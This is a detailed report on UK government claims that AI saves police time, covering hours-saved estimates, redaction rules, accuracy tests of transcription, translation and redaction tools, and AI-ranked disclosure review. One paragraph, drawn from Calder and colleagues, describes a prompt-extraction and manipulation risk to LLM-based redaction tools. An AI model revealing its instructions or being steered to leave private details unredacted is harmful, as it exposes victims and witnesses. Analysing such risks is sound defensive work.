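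Bedfordshire Police, which ran time studies of DocDefender, reported a potential saving of 18,900 officer hours a year from redacting witness statements faster. The Review's estimate for all text redaction before charge, divided evenly among 43 forces, is only about 18,000 hours each, and Bedfordshire is one of the smaller forces. Either the Review's estimate leaves out a lot of redaction or the Bedfordshire projection is too high. Any national total calculated from a rate that averages such projections has the same uncertainty.

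The National Audit Office found that police evaluations are often weak evidence for estimates of this kind. When the College of Policing worked with 20 forces in 2024, many had no system for recording what a new tool or practice achieved. In September 2025, the College's online bank of promising ideas held 329 examples, and the College had labelled 175 of them "untested". The auditors concluded that evaluations had paid too little attention to measuring benefits and to the risks of new ways of working. The College is now writing a standard method for counting hours saved, but the Home Office produced its estimate of six million hours before forces had a common method.

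Saved time is also more useful in long blocks than in short ones. An officer who saves five hours on a video can take a witness statement or visit a victim, but five minutes saved on each of several forms may be too scattered to use. The auditors explain that forces have had limited freedom to turn saved time into anything else, because ministers tied funding to officer numbers and a force can't make officers redundant. Some responded by cutting civilian staff and giving officers desk jobs. The Home Office has promised to stop paying forces to maintain a total number of officers, which should make it easier to reassign people whose work software has reduced.

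The Home Office also has no agreed way to measure police productivity. The National Audit Office pointed out the lack of data in 2015 and 2018. In the white paper, the department promised to define productivity and build the definition into its new system for judging forces. Until it does, there is no national measure for checking whether the six million hours have been saved.

### Other official savings, and earlier ones

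The white paper's other evidence for AI in case work comes from the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme, which gives forces shared software for investigating crimes such as trafficking. The Home Office credits the tools, only some of which use AI, with over £42 million of "opportunity savings" and estimates that a transcription tool alone has saved more than 33,000 investigator hours. An opportunity saving normally means the value of time freed for other work, so forces do not necessarily have £42 million more to spend.

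The 33,000 hours of transcription are hard to reconcile with the £42 million. The National Audit Office reports that 11,000 officer days of redaction are worth about £1.7 million, or roughly £20.60 an hour. At that rate, the transcription hours are worth about £680,000, less than 2 per cent of the £42 million. The rest would require another two million hours, or some other benefit that the white paper doesn't describe. The white paper also gives no period for either figure beyond "to date".

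In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords, the government whip Katz (2026) repeated the £42 million, the 33,000 hours and the 60 per cent. He was drawing on the white paper, so the letter adds no independent support. He was more careful about redaction, though, writing that tools "sometimes" cut the time by up to 60 per cent.

The Home Office cites only "benefits data" for its claim that process automation does ten officers' work for the cost of one. The claim is plausible for a narrow task such as merging duplicate records, because a program can run all night and process an extra thousand records at almost no cost. It is less plausible as an average. An officer's year costs about £37,000 at £20.60 an hour, so at ten officers' work for the cost of one, the £10.1 million spent on the technology so far would have bought some 2,700 officer-years of work.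 The Home Office hasn't claimed anything close to that, only that the programme already saves taxpayers more than it costs to run.

Governments have announced larger totals before. The Policing Productivity Review promised 38 million hours over five years if the police and their partners carried out all its recommendations, and its foreword compared this to repeating the recruitment drive that had just added 20,000 officers. But 20,000 officers work that many hours in about a year, so the saving over five years equals around 4,200 officers. The final phase of the review repeated the mistake. *Improving productivity could create equivalent of 30,000 more police officers and staff* (Jacques, 2024) reported a new total of 60 million hours over five years, which is 12 million a year, or the work of fewer than 7,000 people rather than 30,000. The white paper avoids this error by giving both its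 hours and its officers for a single year.

The estimate of six million hours is close to the 7.6 million a year that the Review first expected from all its proposed reforms combined, including changes to mental health calls and crime recording. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office acted on parts of the Review but didn't track overall progress, and the potential benefits had not yet appeared. The Treasury withdrew money meant for new technology after the 2024 election. An earlier scheme, the Police Transformation Programme, cost £373 million between 2015 and 2020 and had reported £112 million of benefits by the end, against a target of £413 million. The Home Office later reported £220 million of police efficiency savings between 2020-21 and 2024-25, but could give the auditors details for only £25 million.

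### Saving time by changing the rules

Much of the paperwork is mandatory, and the Policing Productivity Review argued for requiring less of it. Since the end of 2020, police have had to complete a 17-part form, the Investigation Management Document, for almost every file they send for a charging decision. At that stage they must also supply full lists of unused material, along with copies of certain types of item that prosecutors presume the defence should see, even if the investigator thinks a particular item is irrelevant to the defence. In the files the police chiefs examined, the average number of unused items rose from six in 2020 to 16 in 2023.

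The Review suggested dropping the form or keeping it only for Crown Court cases. The estimate of 540,000 hours is based on Surrey Police's finding that the form added three hours to each file. The Review also proposed shorter files for some charging decisions, and a pilot in which high-performing forces would charge more suspects themselves when they expected a guilty plea.

Its best-known proposal was an exemption from data protection law so that police could send the CPS unredacted material before charge. One argument for a change, in the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), was that fairly junior officers with no expertise in data protection do most of the redacting. With an exemption, officers would redact only after a decision to charge.

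The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, has campaigned for this change and drafted an amendment. It estimated that the 2020 charging rules added 365,000 hours of redaction a year to officers' work. The Review estimates that the exemption would save 210,000 hours, because it counts only files that never lead to a charge. Together with the 540,000 hours from the form, the two rule changes would save about an eighth of what the Home Office expects from AI. But they need no new software, and officers would stop doing the work altogether instead of doing it faster and checking the result.

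About a fifth of files lead to no charge, so an exemption would remove at least a fifth of the time redaction software saves on pre-charge files. It would remove more if officers could also skip most redaction when the defendant pleads guilty early.

The main legal objection is that the plan could disrupt data sharing with the EU. The Police Federation quotes a press report that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had warned ministers about the plan. According to unnamed sources in that report, the regulator feared that the EU might decide the UK no longer met its data standards and stop personal data flowing freely between them. That would affect businesses and public bodies across the country, which is a lot to risk for 210,000 police hours. The report doesn't show how likely the regulator thought this was.

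There are practical objections too. Files that go to court still need redacting, so an exemption would postpone most of the work, possibly to the weeks before a hearing, when officers have less time. Unredacted files would also give more people access to the addresses and medical details of victims and witnesses. Prosecutors also have a reason to ask for unused material early. If they find a message before charge that helps the defence, they can stop a weak case before the accused and the complainant spend months waiting for trial, as both did in the Croydon case.

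Politicians from both main parties have backed some version of the change but have not secured it. In March 2024 Labour, then in opposition, promised to change the law so that police would no longer have to redact files before sending them to the CPS, as the Police Federation later reminded the government. A month later the Conservative government responded to the Review with money for technology, and Wiltshire Police Federation complained in *Government must amend data law as recommended by its review* (2024) that it had ignored the legal change. The Police Federation's first amendment was lost when the Bill it was attached to fell at the 2024 election. A replacement came before the Lords that December as an amendment to the Bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to Wiltshire Police Federation's *Police Federation-backed amendment to Data Protection Act brought before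 House of Lords* (2024). In January 2026, after that Act had become law, the Home Office was still promising only to examine redaction.

Some changes didn't need Parliament. The Police Federation reports that after it launched its campaign, the CPS and the police chiefs revised their joint principles for redaction, which set out how both should approach their data protection duties.

The government has since favoured technology. In July 2026 it accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations in Jonathan Fisher KC's Independent Review of Disclosure, including a proposal to legislate for the use of AI in disclosure, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). Software would help to identify, review and list material under human supervision, and the agencies would agree a protocol for its ethical use. The law firm Stone King,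 in *Modernising disclosure in criminal cases*, questions whether this will save time if people have to review all the work anyway. That depends on whether checking a schedule is much faster than writing one, which is likely for a short list of CCTV clips but much less certain for a phone download.

It was still unclear in early December whether ministers would also legislate to let police send unredacted files. The rules on what a file must contain have changed since then. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026), dated November, replaces the edition that the Review blamed for much of the extra work. The Review's average of 14 hours describes files prepared under the old edition, so if the new one changes preparation time, forces will need new timings before they can tell how many hours AI has saved.

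## Accuracy tests of transcription, translation and redaction

The time these tools save depends partly on how much of their output someone has to correct. British evidence on transcription is detailed because linguists at the University of York have spent several years testing speech recognition on the accents and kinds of recording that police deal with. The evidence on translation is thinner and consists mostly of individual examples. A government unit has compared the accuracy of video redaction products but left the figures out of its public account.

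### How speech becomes a transcript

Transcription software cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the strength of the sound at different pitches in each. Older systems then used three separate models to match the measurements to speech sounds, the sounds to letters, and the letters to likely words and phrases. Modern systems use one large neural network, trained on years' worth of recordings and their transcripts, to convert sound directly into words. Both choose the most probable words, given the sounds and the patterns of ordinary language. When a speaker mumbles, the software relies more on the language patterns and tends to produce a normal-looking sentence, even if the speaker said something else.

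A police interview has at least two speakers and often a solicitor as well, so the software also has to work out who said what, a task called diarisation. It finds the stretches that contain speech, describes each voice numerically, groups the stretches that sound alike and gives the groups labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". It then uses timings to match the words to the speakers. Some products pass the result through a large language model to correct spelling or speaker labels. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models could affect criminal cases, cites research showing that this step can add errors if nobody has adapted the model to the job.

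The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with one that a person has carefully prepared, and counts the words that the software replaced, left out or added. Dividing that total by the number of words in the person's version gives the rate. Suppose the man arrested outside the pub tells the police:

"I didn't go back in there to look for him after that."

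The sentence has 12 words. If the software writes "did" for "didn't", it makes one error, a rate of 8.3 per cent. That is slightly better than the average in York's latest tests, but the man now seems to admit that he went looking for a fight, which would badly damage his claim of self-defence. If the software instead leaves out "in" and "to", the rate doubles to 16.7 per cent, but the meaning survives. The standard rate also ignores speaker labels, so a transcript with every word right could print the officer's accusation as the suspect's answer and still score zero errors.

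### Accents and individual voices

In November 2026 the York team published *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026), a study of how transcription errors affected meaning. The researchers used five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, who had talked in a quiet room, each wearing a microphone at the neck. They ran the recordings through CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recognition model.

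The software made 1,341 errors in a little over an hour of speech, or about 20 a minute. Of the errors, 59 per cent were replaced words, 37 per cent were omitted words and 4 per cent were added words. The researchers counted fairly leniently. When the software transcribed "summer's" as "some of us", they recorded one error, where the usual method would record three.

The replacements lost the original meaning in 88.5 per cent of cases. About half of all replacements made no sense in context, which gives a reader a reason to check the recording. "Gurmukhi", a script for writing Punjabi, became "good monkey". The more dangerous replacements were the 26.5 per cent that changed the meaning but read naturally and sounded like the original. On the study's figures, these occurred about three times a minute. Some hardly matter, but one changed "I did look at that" to "I didn't look at that". In 17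 places the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, for example writing "both of you" for "both of us". In an account of a fight with several people present, such a swap can change who appears to have taken part.

Error rates differed widely between speakers. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) used the same recordings and found an average word error rate of 9.88 per cent, with individual rates from 3.06 to 32.39 per cent. Nine of the 13 men had rates between 6 and 8.5 per cent. The highest rate was for a man the researchers call Matthew, who spoke quickly and indistinctly and often broke off or repeated himself mid-word. His five minutes of speech produced 399 errors, about three in ten of the total.

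Accent explained only some of the differences. The researchers attributed one Bradford man's high error rate largely to his accent, in which "the" can almost disappear. Yet the software did better with the Punjabi English speakers than with the others, partly because the other group had only four men, and two, including Matthew, had voices that were hard for it to process. Hesitation didn't reliably predict errors either. The man who hesitated most had an average result because he mainly said "um" and "uh", which CrisperWhisper usually transcribes correctly. A force therefore can't tell from an average, or from a suspect's background, how well the software will transcribe his speech.

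Real interviews would probably be harder to transcribe than the test recordings, which the York team limited to one voice at a time because speech recognition software has difficulty separating speakers. The team also made its reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, and found that it had missed several errors in the early rounds. If any remain, the true error rate is slightly higher than the reported one.

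Some systems are more accurate than CrisperWhisper. Harrington and colleagues report that the leaders on a public ranking now get around 4.4 per cent of words wrong on average, and that the top system gets about 2 per cent wrong when people read aloud and 5 to 12 per cent when they speak freely. In 2005 the best systems got 20 to 30 per cent wrong. The error rates that software companies advertise may come from tests on reading aloud, so police buyers need to ask what kind of speech the company tested.

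An older experiment shows that two accents can have similar error rates but different kinds of error. *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (Harrington, 2023) tested products from Amazon, Google and Rev on two speakers from southern England and two from West Yorkshire. Amazon's product did best, with error rates from 13.9 per cent for clean recordings of southern speech to 26.4 per cent for Yorkshire speech with background noise. Those numbers are out of date, and with only four speakers the difference between accents was not statistically significant.

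The kinds of error differed more clearly. On the clean recordings, Amazon's product replaced words 16 times for the southern speakers and 33 times for the Yorkshire speakers, but left out more of the southerners' words. Many of the words missing from the southern transcripts were fillers such as "um", whose loss rarely matters. In the Yorkshire transcripts, "muddy" became "moody" and "haircut" became "airport". Harrington suggests that developers train these systems on too much southern speech, so northern vowels lead the software to the wrong word. Newcastle speech causes similar trouble, which *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) examines using recordings of spontaneous conversation. According to Harrington and colleagues, an earlier study by Serditova, Tang and a third researcher traced most of the errors to pronunciation.

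### Noise, gaps and invented words

Police also want transcripts of recordings with much worse sound than an interview. Harrington and other researchers sent a freedom of information request to all 43 forces, and the replies showed that several were exploring automatic transcription of body-worn video and 999 calls. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* to the House of Lords Public Service Committee reports this and urges extreme caution with body-worn video because the important speech may come from far away. Outside the pub, an officer's chest camera would record the officer clearly, but the two men's argument might be faint under music and traffic.

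Even mild background noise raised error rates by an average of eight percentage points in Harrington's 2023 experiment. She also describes a 2022 test in which 12 commercial services transcribed a phone recording of five people in a busy restaurant. The best service, Microsoft's, got an average of only 70 per cent of the words right in 19 fairly clear remarks by single speakers that the researchers had selected. Her evidence to the Lords includes an example from a noisy pub, where a system transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage". Speech recognition has improved since the 2022 test, so the 70 per cent figure is a poor guide to current products. But overlapping voices and distant microphones still cause errors, and Harrington advised the Lords that AI should not be used to transcribe poor-quality evidential recordings.

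Software may also supply words for speech that nobody can make out. In the 2026 study, the researchers judged 69 passages unintelligible and left them out of the error count. CrisperWhisper supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. A careful human transcriber would mark such passages "unintelligible" to warn the reader not to rely on them.

Elsewhere the software dropped 11 seconds of clear speech, around 50 words, from one man's recording. A gap like that could seriously damage a defendant's case, because under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 a court may draw conclusions against a defendant who relies at trial on something he did not mention in his police interview. If the man had said in those 11 seconds that the doorman hit him first, the transcript would make his defence look like a late invention. The recording would prove otherwise,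 but Harrington explained in 2023 that courts often read the transcript and never hear the recording.

Whisper models can also invent longer passages unconnected to the recording, which researchers call hallucination. CrisperWhisper's developers say they have greatly reduced this error. The York team found only one case, a 15-word remark that appeared twice, but its test was easy because it used clear recordings of one person talking.

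Other errors come from a product's settings. A witness statement should repeat a suspect's swear words exactly, but most transcription tools automatically remove them, according to *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement, and report writing in Hertfordshire* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025). Removing them may make a threat read like an ordinary complaint. Calder and colleagues explain that the precise words can help prove an offence such as assault, or show what an officer and a suspect said during an arrest.

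Transcripts by people also have serious faults. The clerks who type up police interviews receive little or no training in transcription and summarise large parts of what they hear. When three of them transcribed the same unanswered question, one wrote "no response", another "no audible reply" and the third "defendant remained silent", which sounds more like a deliberate refusal. In her evidence to the Lords, Harrington describes a recording in which police thought people were discussing weights of drugs, but an expert found that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym.

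A full machine transcript that someone corrects could therefore be better than a clerk's summary. Harrington thought so in 2023, partly because the errors in Amazon's transcripts were easy to identify. Her team's 2026 results suggest that errors can be harder to spot, since more than a quarter of the wrong words looked and sounded right. Accurate software would leave police fewer such errors to find, though how often they notice them is a separate question.

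### Translation

Translation software splits a sentence into words and parts of words and represents each one as numbers that depend on the words around it. It then writes the translation piece by piece, choosing a likely next piece based on the original and what it has written so far. Large language models can translate in much the same way. If the original is a recording, the software usually transcribes it first, and any mistake in the transcript carries over into the translation.

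Accuracy is harder to measure for translation because a sentence can have several good translations. Testers can ask bilingual reviewers to mark errors and grade their seriousness, but this is slow and expensive. Automatic scores are faster and typically measure how closely the software's version matches a human translator's. They can share the main weakness of the word error rate, because a missing "not" may barely lower the score of a long document.

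Greta Esposito, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, tried Google Translate on the transcripts of two police interviews conducted through English-Italian interpreters. She describes the early results in *Interpreting and translation in the police setting*, an article for CREST, a British centre that researches security threats. One person said in English, "it could have been me", then explained that they could have been the murder victim. The English phrase can refer to either a victim or a culprit, but Google Translate produced an Italian phrase that means "I could have done it", which made the remark sound like a partial confession.

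The software correctly translated the rest of the sentence, which made the intended meaning clear. A careful Italian reader might have noticed the contradiction, but someone searching a long file for admissions might have copied only the first half. Esposito concluded that a person still needs to correct the software's translations. Her article covers two interviews in one language pair and gives no error rate, so it can't show how often serious errors occur or whether newer models make fewer.

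Human interpreters also changed the meaning in these interviews. An officer asked in Italian what a woman had said about someone called Amanda, which presumed that she had said something. The interpreter instead asked whether she had said anything about Amanda. Even a translation with every word right can leave an answer ambiguous. If an officer asks, "Didn't they come?", people from different language backgrounds may answer "yes" and mean opposite things. An interpreter in the room can ask what the person meant.

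Translation errors are harder to find than transcription errors, because an officer who speaks no Polish can't check a translation from Polish against the original. Vieira (2024) warned in *Uses of AI Translation in Public Services*, a report on a survey that included police, that errors are common and may be hard to identify for people who don't know both languages. Fluent output makes errors harder to notice, because an English reader sees a normal sentence and has no reason to have it checked. Calder and colleagues add that translation tools may soften offensive language or misread dialect and idiom, including slang terms for people and illegal goods.

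Some of the ways courts deal with a disputed human translation don't work for software. Under the Home Office guidance *Criminal investigations use of interpreters*, a foreign-language witness statement goes into the court papers next to its translation, so anyone who reads both languages can compare them. That check works just as well for a machine translation. But if the two sides disagree about what a defendant said in an interview through an interpreter, the court needs evidence from the interpreter, because the officer's account would be hearsay. Software can't give evidence or explain its wording. A force that used it for an interview would need to keep the recording and pay a qualified translator to go through it again.

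*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) reports that in the Ramirez-Mendoza case, a United States court held that evidence from police conversations through Google Translate was deficient because the app could not guarantee that someone had given consent knowingly and voluntarily. The ruling doesn't bind English courts, but it shows that a translation may be good enough for a simple conversation and still be inadequate when a person's legal rights depend on understanding a question.

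In June the government promised that independent testers would check AI models for accuracy and bias, and named the translation of evidence as an area where this was vital. The announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, says the work will build on existing tests of live facial recognition but gives no other detail of method or timetable. Those tests are a useful precedent for independence and for comparing results between groups of people. Translation is harder to score than face matching, though, because competent translators may disagree about a sentence. A convincing test would need bilingual reviewers. It would also need separate results for each language, because software that translates French well may do much worse with a language for which it had little training material. Errors that change who did what would need to be counted separately from clumsy phrasing.

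The government cites as a success an investigation in which software instantly translated as much data as half a million e-books hold. The police then arrested a serious organised crime gang. Rough translation can be very useful in such searches, because a linguist can check the few passages that matter before anyone relies on them. Detectives may still miss a message if the software mistranslates the word that would have caught their attention. The example doesn't show that the translations were accurate enough to use as evidence at trial.

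### Redaction

Redaction software first converts any scanned pages into text. It finds phone numbers, postcodes and dates of birth mainly by their format. It needs a model that uses context to find names, because "Will", "Rose" and "Mark" can also be ordinary words. The software suggests a mask for each item in the categories the user has chosen. After the user approves the masks, the software should delete the text underneath, because a black box drawn over a name may leave the name in the file, where anyone can copy it.

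Once a detail is found, someone has to decide whether to remove it. In the assault case, the prosecutor needs the doorman's name but not his home address. A statement can also identify people without naming them. Anyone living nearby could identify "the bouncer who coaches the under-12s", but software that looks for names and addresses would probably leave that phrase in.

For video, a detector draws a box around anything in each frame that looks like a face or a number plate. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the software can follow a person across the picture and fill short gaps where the detector lost the face. Finally, the software blurs the contents of the boxes and saves a new copy.

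The soundtrack needs redacting as well. One automatic method is to transcribe it, search the transcript for personal details and mute the matching sections, but transcription errors then cause redaction errors. In the York study, CrisperWhisper transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" eight times out of 13. It wrote "a cool little" for Eccleshill, a district of Bradford. A search for place names would miss that, and a witness's address could stay audible in the finished video.

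Testers use two measures for redaction software. Recall is the share of the details needing redaction that the software masks. Precision is the share of its masks that cover something that needed redaction. Suppose a set of statements contains 100 details that need redaction, and the software masks 110 items, including 95 of those details. Its recall is 95 per cent and its precision is 86 per cent (95 out of 110). Five private details remain visible, and 15 items are masked unnecessarily. Changing the software to mask anything doubtful generally raises recall and lowers precision.

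A very high recall can still be too low for video. An hour of footage at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames. If a child is visible throughout and the tool finds her face in 99.9 per cent of frames, it leaves her exposed in 90. Those frames last 3.6 seconds, but a viewer can pause the video on any of them. The tool's recall is 99.9 per cent when measured by frames, but zero when measured by people who stayed hidden throughout.

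A tracker will fill many of the single-frame gaps. But misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, when someone turns away or walks through a dark doorway, and the tracker then has little information to use. A police force would learn more from the number of people who stayed hidden for a whole video than from the percentage of frames in which people were hidden, especially if the test used shaky body-worn footage filmed at night.

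If the software leaves the doorman's address visible and the accused reads it, nobody can take the information back. The doorman may face threats or decide not to testify, and the force may have broken data protection law. Wrongly hiding something is easier to fix because the police keep the original, and a blur or black bar shows where something is missing. But someone has to realise that it matters and ask for the hidden material. If the software blurs the face of a man by the door who the suspect says attacked him first, a prosecutor could decide on a charge without seeing the best support for self-defence. In a document, software looking for dates of birth might mask the date of a threatening message.

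Failing to redact a sensitive detail is usually worse in a copy that may reach the accused, so it makes sense to accept some unnecessary redactions there. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge has more need of the complete evidence, and a stray phone number in the prosecutor's copy is less likely to endanger anyone. Using one setting for both copies would either expose witnesses or hide evidence more often than necessary.

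Redaction tools built on large language models may also be vulnerable to manipulation. Calder and colleagues describe how an attacker might trick such a tool into revealing its hidden instructions, including the categories of information it is supposed to remove, and then try to change those categories so that some private details stay in. They present this as a risk and do not report a case of it in a police force.

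### Published results for police tools

The Accelerated Capability Environment reviewed six video redaction products, but its public case study doesn't name them or give their recall or precision. A force can learn from it that some products are more mature than others, but not whether the fastest one misses one face in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Bedfordshire Police reported an estimate of officer hours for DocDefender, its text redaction tool, which doesn't measure how many names the software missed.

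The position is similar for Justice Transcribe, which the probation service uses and the police may adopt. The Ministry of Justice regularly publishes the number of meetings the tool has summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but Harrington and colleagues point out that these releases contain no measure of accuracy. The College of Policing is reviewing AI tools for digital investigations, some of which can transcribe and translate, and refers to some internal evaluation of them. Defence lawyers and other forces can make little use of internal results unless someone releases them.

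York's results are public but concern general products. They would apply directly to a police tool only if its supplier used the same model and settings. Even then, the supplier may change the error rate by updating the model without changing the product's name.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird published an evaluation of ADA, the Hertfordshire tool that drafts witness statements. The first version transcribed recorded video calls between officers and victims of domestic abuse. It produced a draft statement two or three minutes after the call, which the officer and the witness then checked. The evaluation found few mistakes in spelling or grammar, but the statements contained small errors and omissions, and some content that the software had invented. The drafts also used words that witnesses would not normally use, and their accounts of the incident were not very clear. ADA helped officers who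 had difficulty writing statements, but experienced officers wrote better ones without it.

In one draft, ADA described a woman as of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. If the witness had signed that statement and the woman turned out to be tall and blonde, the defence could have used the mistake to attack the witness's reliability. Correcting the draft before signature doesn't fully remove the problem, because the defence may still see the faulty version among the unused material. Calder and colleagues warn that defence lawyers could then suggest the witness had changed her account.

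The evaluation doesn't show how often such inventions occur. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird assessed grammar, readability and style, and interviewed people who used the tool or had an interest in it. They also compared ADA's statements with human ones, but as Calder and colleagues point out, the two sets came from different interviews. To measure the rate, someone would have to check a sample of ADA's statements line by line against the recordings. The evaluation came out in March 2025, when Hertfordshire was about to replace the version it covered and the developers had a completely revised one ready for its first trials.

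## Using AI to review and summarise evidence

Ministers' case that AI can review evidence in hours instead of weeks relies largely on two investigations. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government described a kidnapping case in which police reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and soon had a guilty plea. The other was the gang investigation in which software translated data equal to half a million e-books.

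The government did not name the forces or the software, give dates, or describe any check on what the software missed. The kidnapping resembles one in Cumbria described in *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police* (Arroyo, 2024), a post on the blog of the video search company BriefCam. In that case, there were 1,200 hours of relevant footage and officers identified the suspect in under an hour. The figures differ from the government's, so these may be separate cases, and a supplier's blog is no more independent than a ministerial announcement.

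An officer watching 800 hours of video at normal speed would need more than 21 working weeks. In three hours, officers could watch only a small part of it, so presumably the software searched the footage and they looked at the clips it found. Without such software, officers would start with the cameras nearest the scene and fast-forward through the rest rather than watch all 800 hours, so the real saving is smaller than 797 hours. It is also unclear whether the three hours were the computer's time or the officers'.

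The e-book is an even looser measure of how much text the software translated, because a single photograph can take up more space than a novel. An e-book without pictures takes up about a megabyte, so half a million come to roughly half a terabyte. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), the independent review behind the July reforms, gives 6.5 terabytes as the size of the largest case at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery.

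One success shows that a tool can find something useful in a real investigation, but not how often it will. Even a tool that works in only one investigation in 20 could succeed the first time anyone tries it. The government also chose these two cases after it knew their outcomes, and it hasn't said how many trials it chose them from.

The guilty plea suggests that the footage police found was convincing, but it also ended the case before a defence lawyer had much reason to ask about the footage nobody watched. That footage may show a second kidnapper, or someone who could support the accused's account.

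Independent tests of AI on police video are scarce. Princeton University's engineering school reports one that used 185 hours of public footage from US police departments. Thirty-three students annotated clips of between one second and one minute, and the researchers compared the software's answers with these annotations. The researchers concluded that the general-purpose models they tried, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, did not work well enough for police to deploy. They did not test the specialised products that police buy, and newer general-purpose models may do better. The kidnapping example has no comparable annotations, so nobody can calculate what share of the important moments the software found.

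### What the law requires police to look for

Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) presents PoliceAI's CCTV tools as a way to establish leads earlier, for example in a kidnapping, where one clear picture of the kidnapper may be enough to find him. Disclosure is harder for software because the police also have to find material that weakens their own case.

Section 23 of the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* requires the government to issue a code of practice designed to make sure that investigators pursue all reasonable lines of enquiry, and that they record and keep information that may be relevant. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the ministers' response to Fisher, explains that these enquiries must include ones that point away from the suspect. For example, officers investigating a punch outside a pub can't collect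 only the camera angle that shows it.

Under the code's very broad definition, material is relevant if it has some bearing on the offence, the person under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not affect the case. Anything relevant that the prosecution doesn't plan to use goes on a schedule. Fisher heard that officers often interpret "some bearing" to cover nearly everything they have gathered, because they are nervous of missing something.

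The test for handing material to the defence is narrower, though still broad. Section 3 of the Act covers anything that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the case for the prosecution" or of assisting the accused. The words "might" and "capable of" mean that an item only needs the potential to help, though "reasonably" requires rational grounds. In Barkshire (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the test extends to anything that may undermine confidence in the accuracy of prosecution evidence or give the defence a measure of support. If the prosecutor has no such material, the Act requires them to say so in writing.

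In the assault case, the threat that the injured man sent on the Thursday clearly meets the test. A message in which his friend admits to drinking eight pints and remembering little might also meet it, because the defence could use it to challenge the friend's evidence. A message about a football result probably isn't even relevant, unless the two men were arguing about the match. Software that looked only for threats would miss the friend's message.

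Even experienced people disagree about the test. Investigators told Fisher that two disclosure officers can look at the same item and reach opposite conclusions. This makes the software harder to train and assess, because both depend on people deciding the right answer first.

The courts have already accepted that nobody will read everything in the largest cases. In R v R (2015), which concerned long and complex fraud cases, the Court of Appeal endorsed search tools and "dip sampling", in which officers read a selection of documents to judge the rest. It expected the prosecution to explain its approach in a Disclosure Management Document, which goes to the defence and the court.

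### How software ranks documents

Most agencies still rely on keyword searches. The software extracts the text of each file, builds an index of the words and lists the files that contain the officer's search term. The officer can combine terms, allow for different spellings, look for two words near each other or filter the results by date. This works well when the officer knows which words to expect, but it can miss a threat such as "I know where you drink", which contains none of the usual threatening words.

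With machine learning tools, an officer first labels a batch of files as relevant or not relevant, and the software works out which features distinguish the two groups. The simplest tools give each word a weight, so a pub's name might raise a message's score and "invoice" might lower it. More advanced tools represent the meaning of a passage as numbers, which lets them connect "I know where you drink" with a threat that uses different words. The software then scores every unread file and ranks them by likely relevance.

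The officer reads the files from the top of the list, and the software uses each decision as a new example to revise the order. Lawyers call the general method "technology assisted review" and the version that keeps updating "continuous active learning" (Eddison-Cook, *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, 2026). Some tools also flag files that the officer marked as irrelevant but that resemble relevant ones.

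The ranking depends heavily on officers' early labelling decisions. If they start with the prosecution's version of the fight, they will label messages in which the accused sounds angry, and the software will find more of those. A document that helps the defence for a reason nobody has considered may not resemble any of the examples. If the accused later says the doorman hit him first, officers can label new examples and run the ranking again, whereas in a manual review they would have to go back through the whole download.

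Some files may never enter the ranking. In February 2024 the SFO discovered that it had set up its review tool, OpenText Axcelerate, incorrectly and that searches had left out some documents because of their formatting. The agency corrected the settings for new material and began re-analysing older material where necessary. It told Fisher that it had so far found nothing new of significance. He concluded that agencies should keep using such tools but maintain them regularly and test them rigorously.

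According to Fisher, the SFO used the ranking to change the order in which people read documents, and a reviewer still considered each one. Most of the potential saving and most of the risk come from stopping the review before the end of the list.

### Four million documents, and the ones nobody reads

The UK government said in July that an average fraud case contains over four million documents. Suppose a case has four million, of which 40,000 are relevant. If the software has 90 per cent recall, it finds 36,000 of the relevant documents. If its precision is 50 per cent, half of the documents it flags are relevant.

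| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for officers to read | 36,000 | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| Discarded unread | 4,000 | 3,924,000 | 3,928,000 |
| All documents | 40,000 | 3,960,000 | 4,000,000 |

Officers read less than 2 per cent of the four million documents. At a minute per document, that takes one person 1,200 hours, or about eight months, whereas reading them all would take 37 years. The software has made the review feasible, but eight months is far longer than "hours instead of weeks".

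The software missed 4,000 relevant documents, about one in every thousand that it discarded. An officer who spends an afternoon browsing the discarded documents will see almost nothing of interest and may conclude that the search worked perfectly. The overall accuracy figure does not reveal these misses either. The software classified 99 per cent of the documents correctly, but a program that found no relevant documents and discarded all four million would also score 99 per cent.

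A better check is to have someone read a random sample of the discarded documents and use it to estimate how many were wrongly discarded in total. The sample has to be large because such documents are rare among the discards.

| Discards sampled | Relevant documents expected | Chance of finding none | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 36% | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 50 hours |
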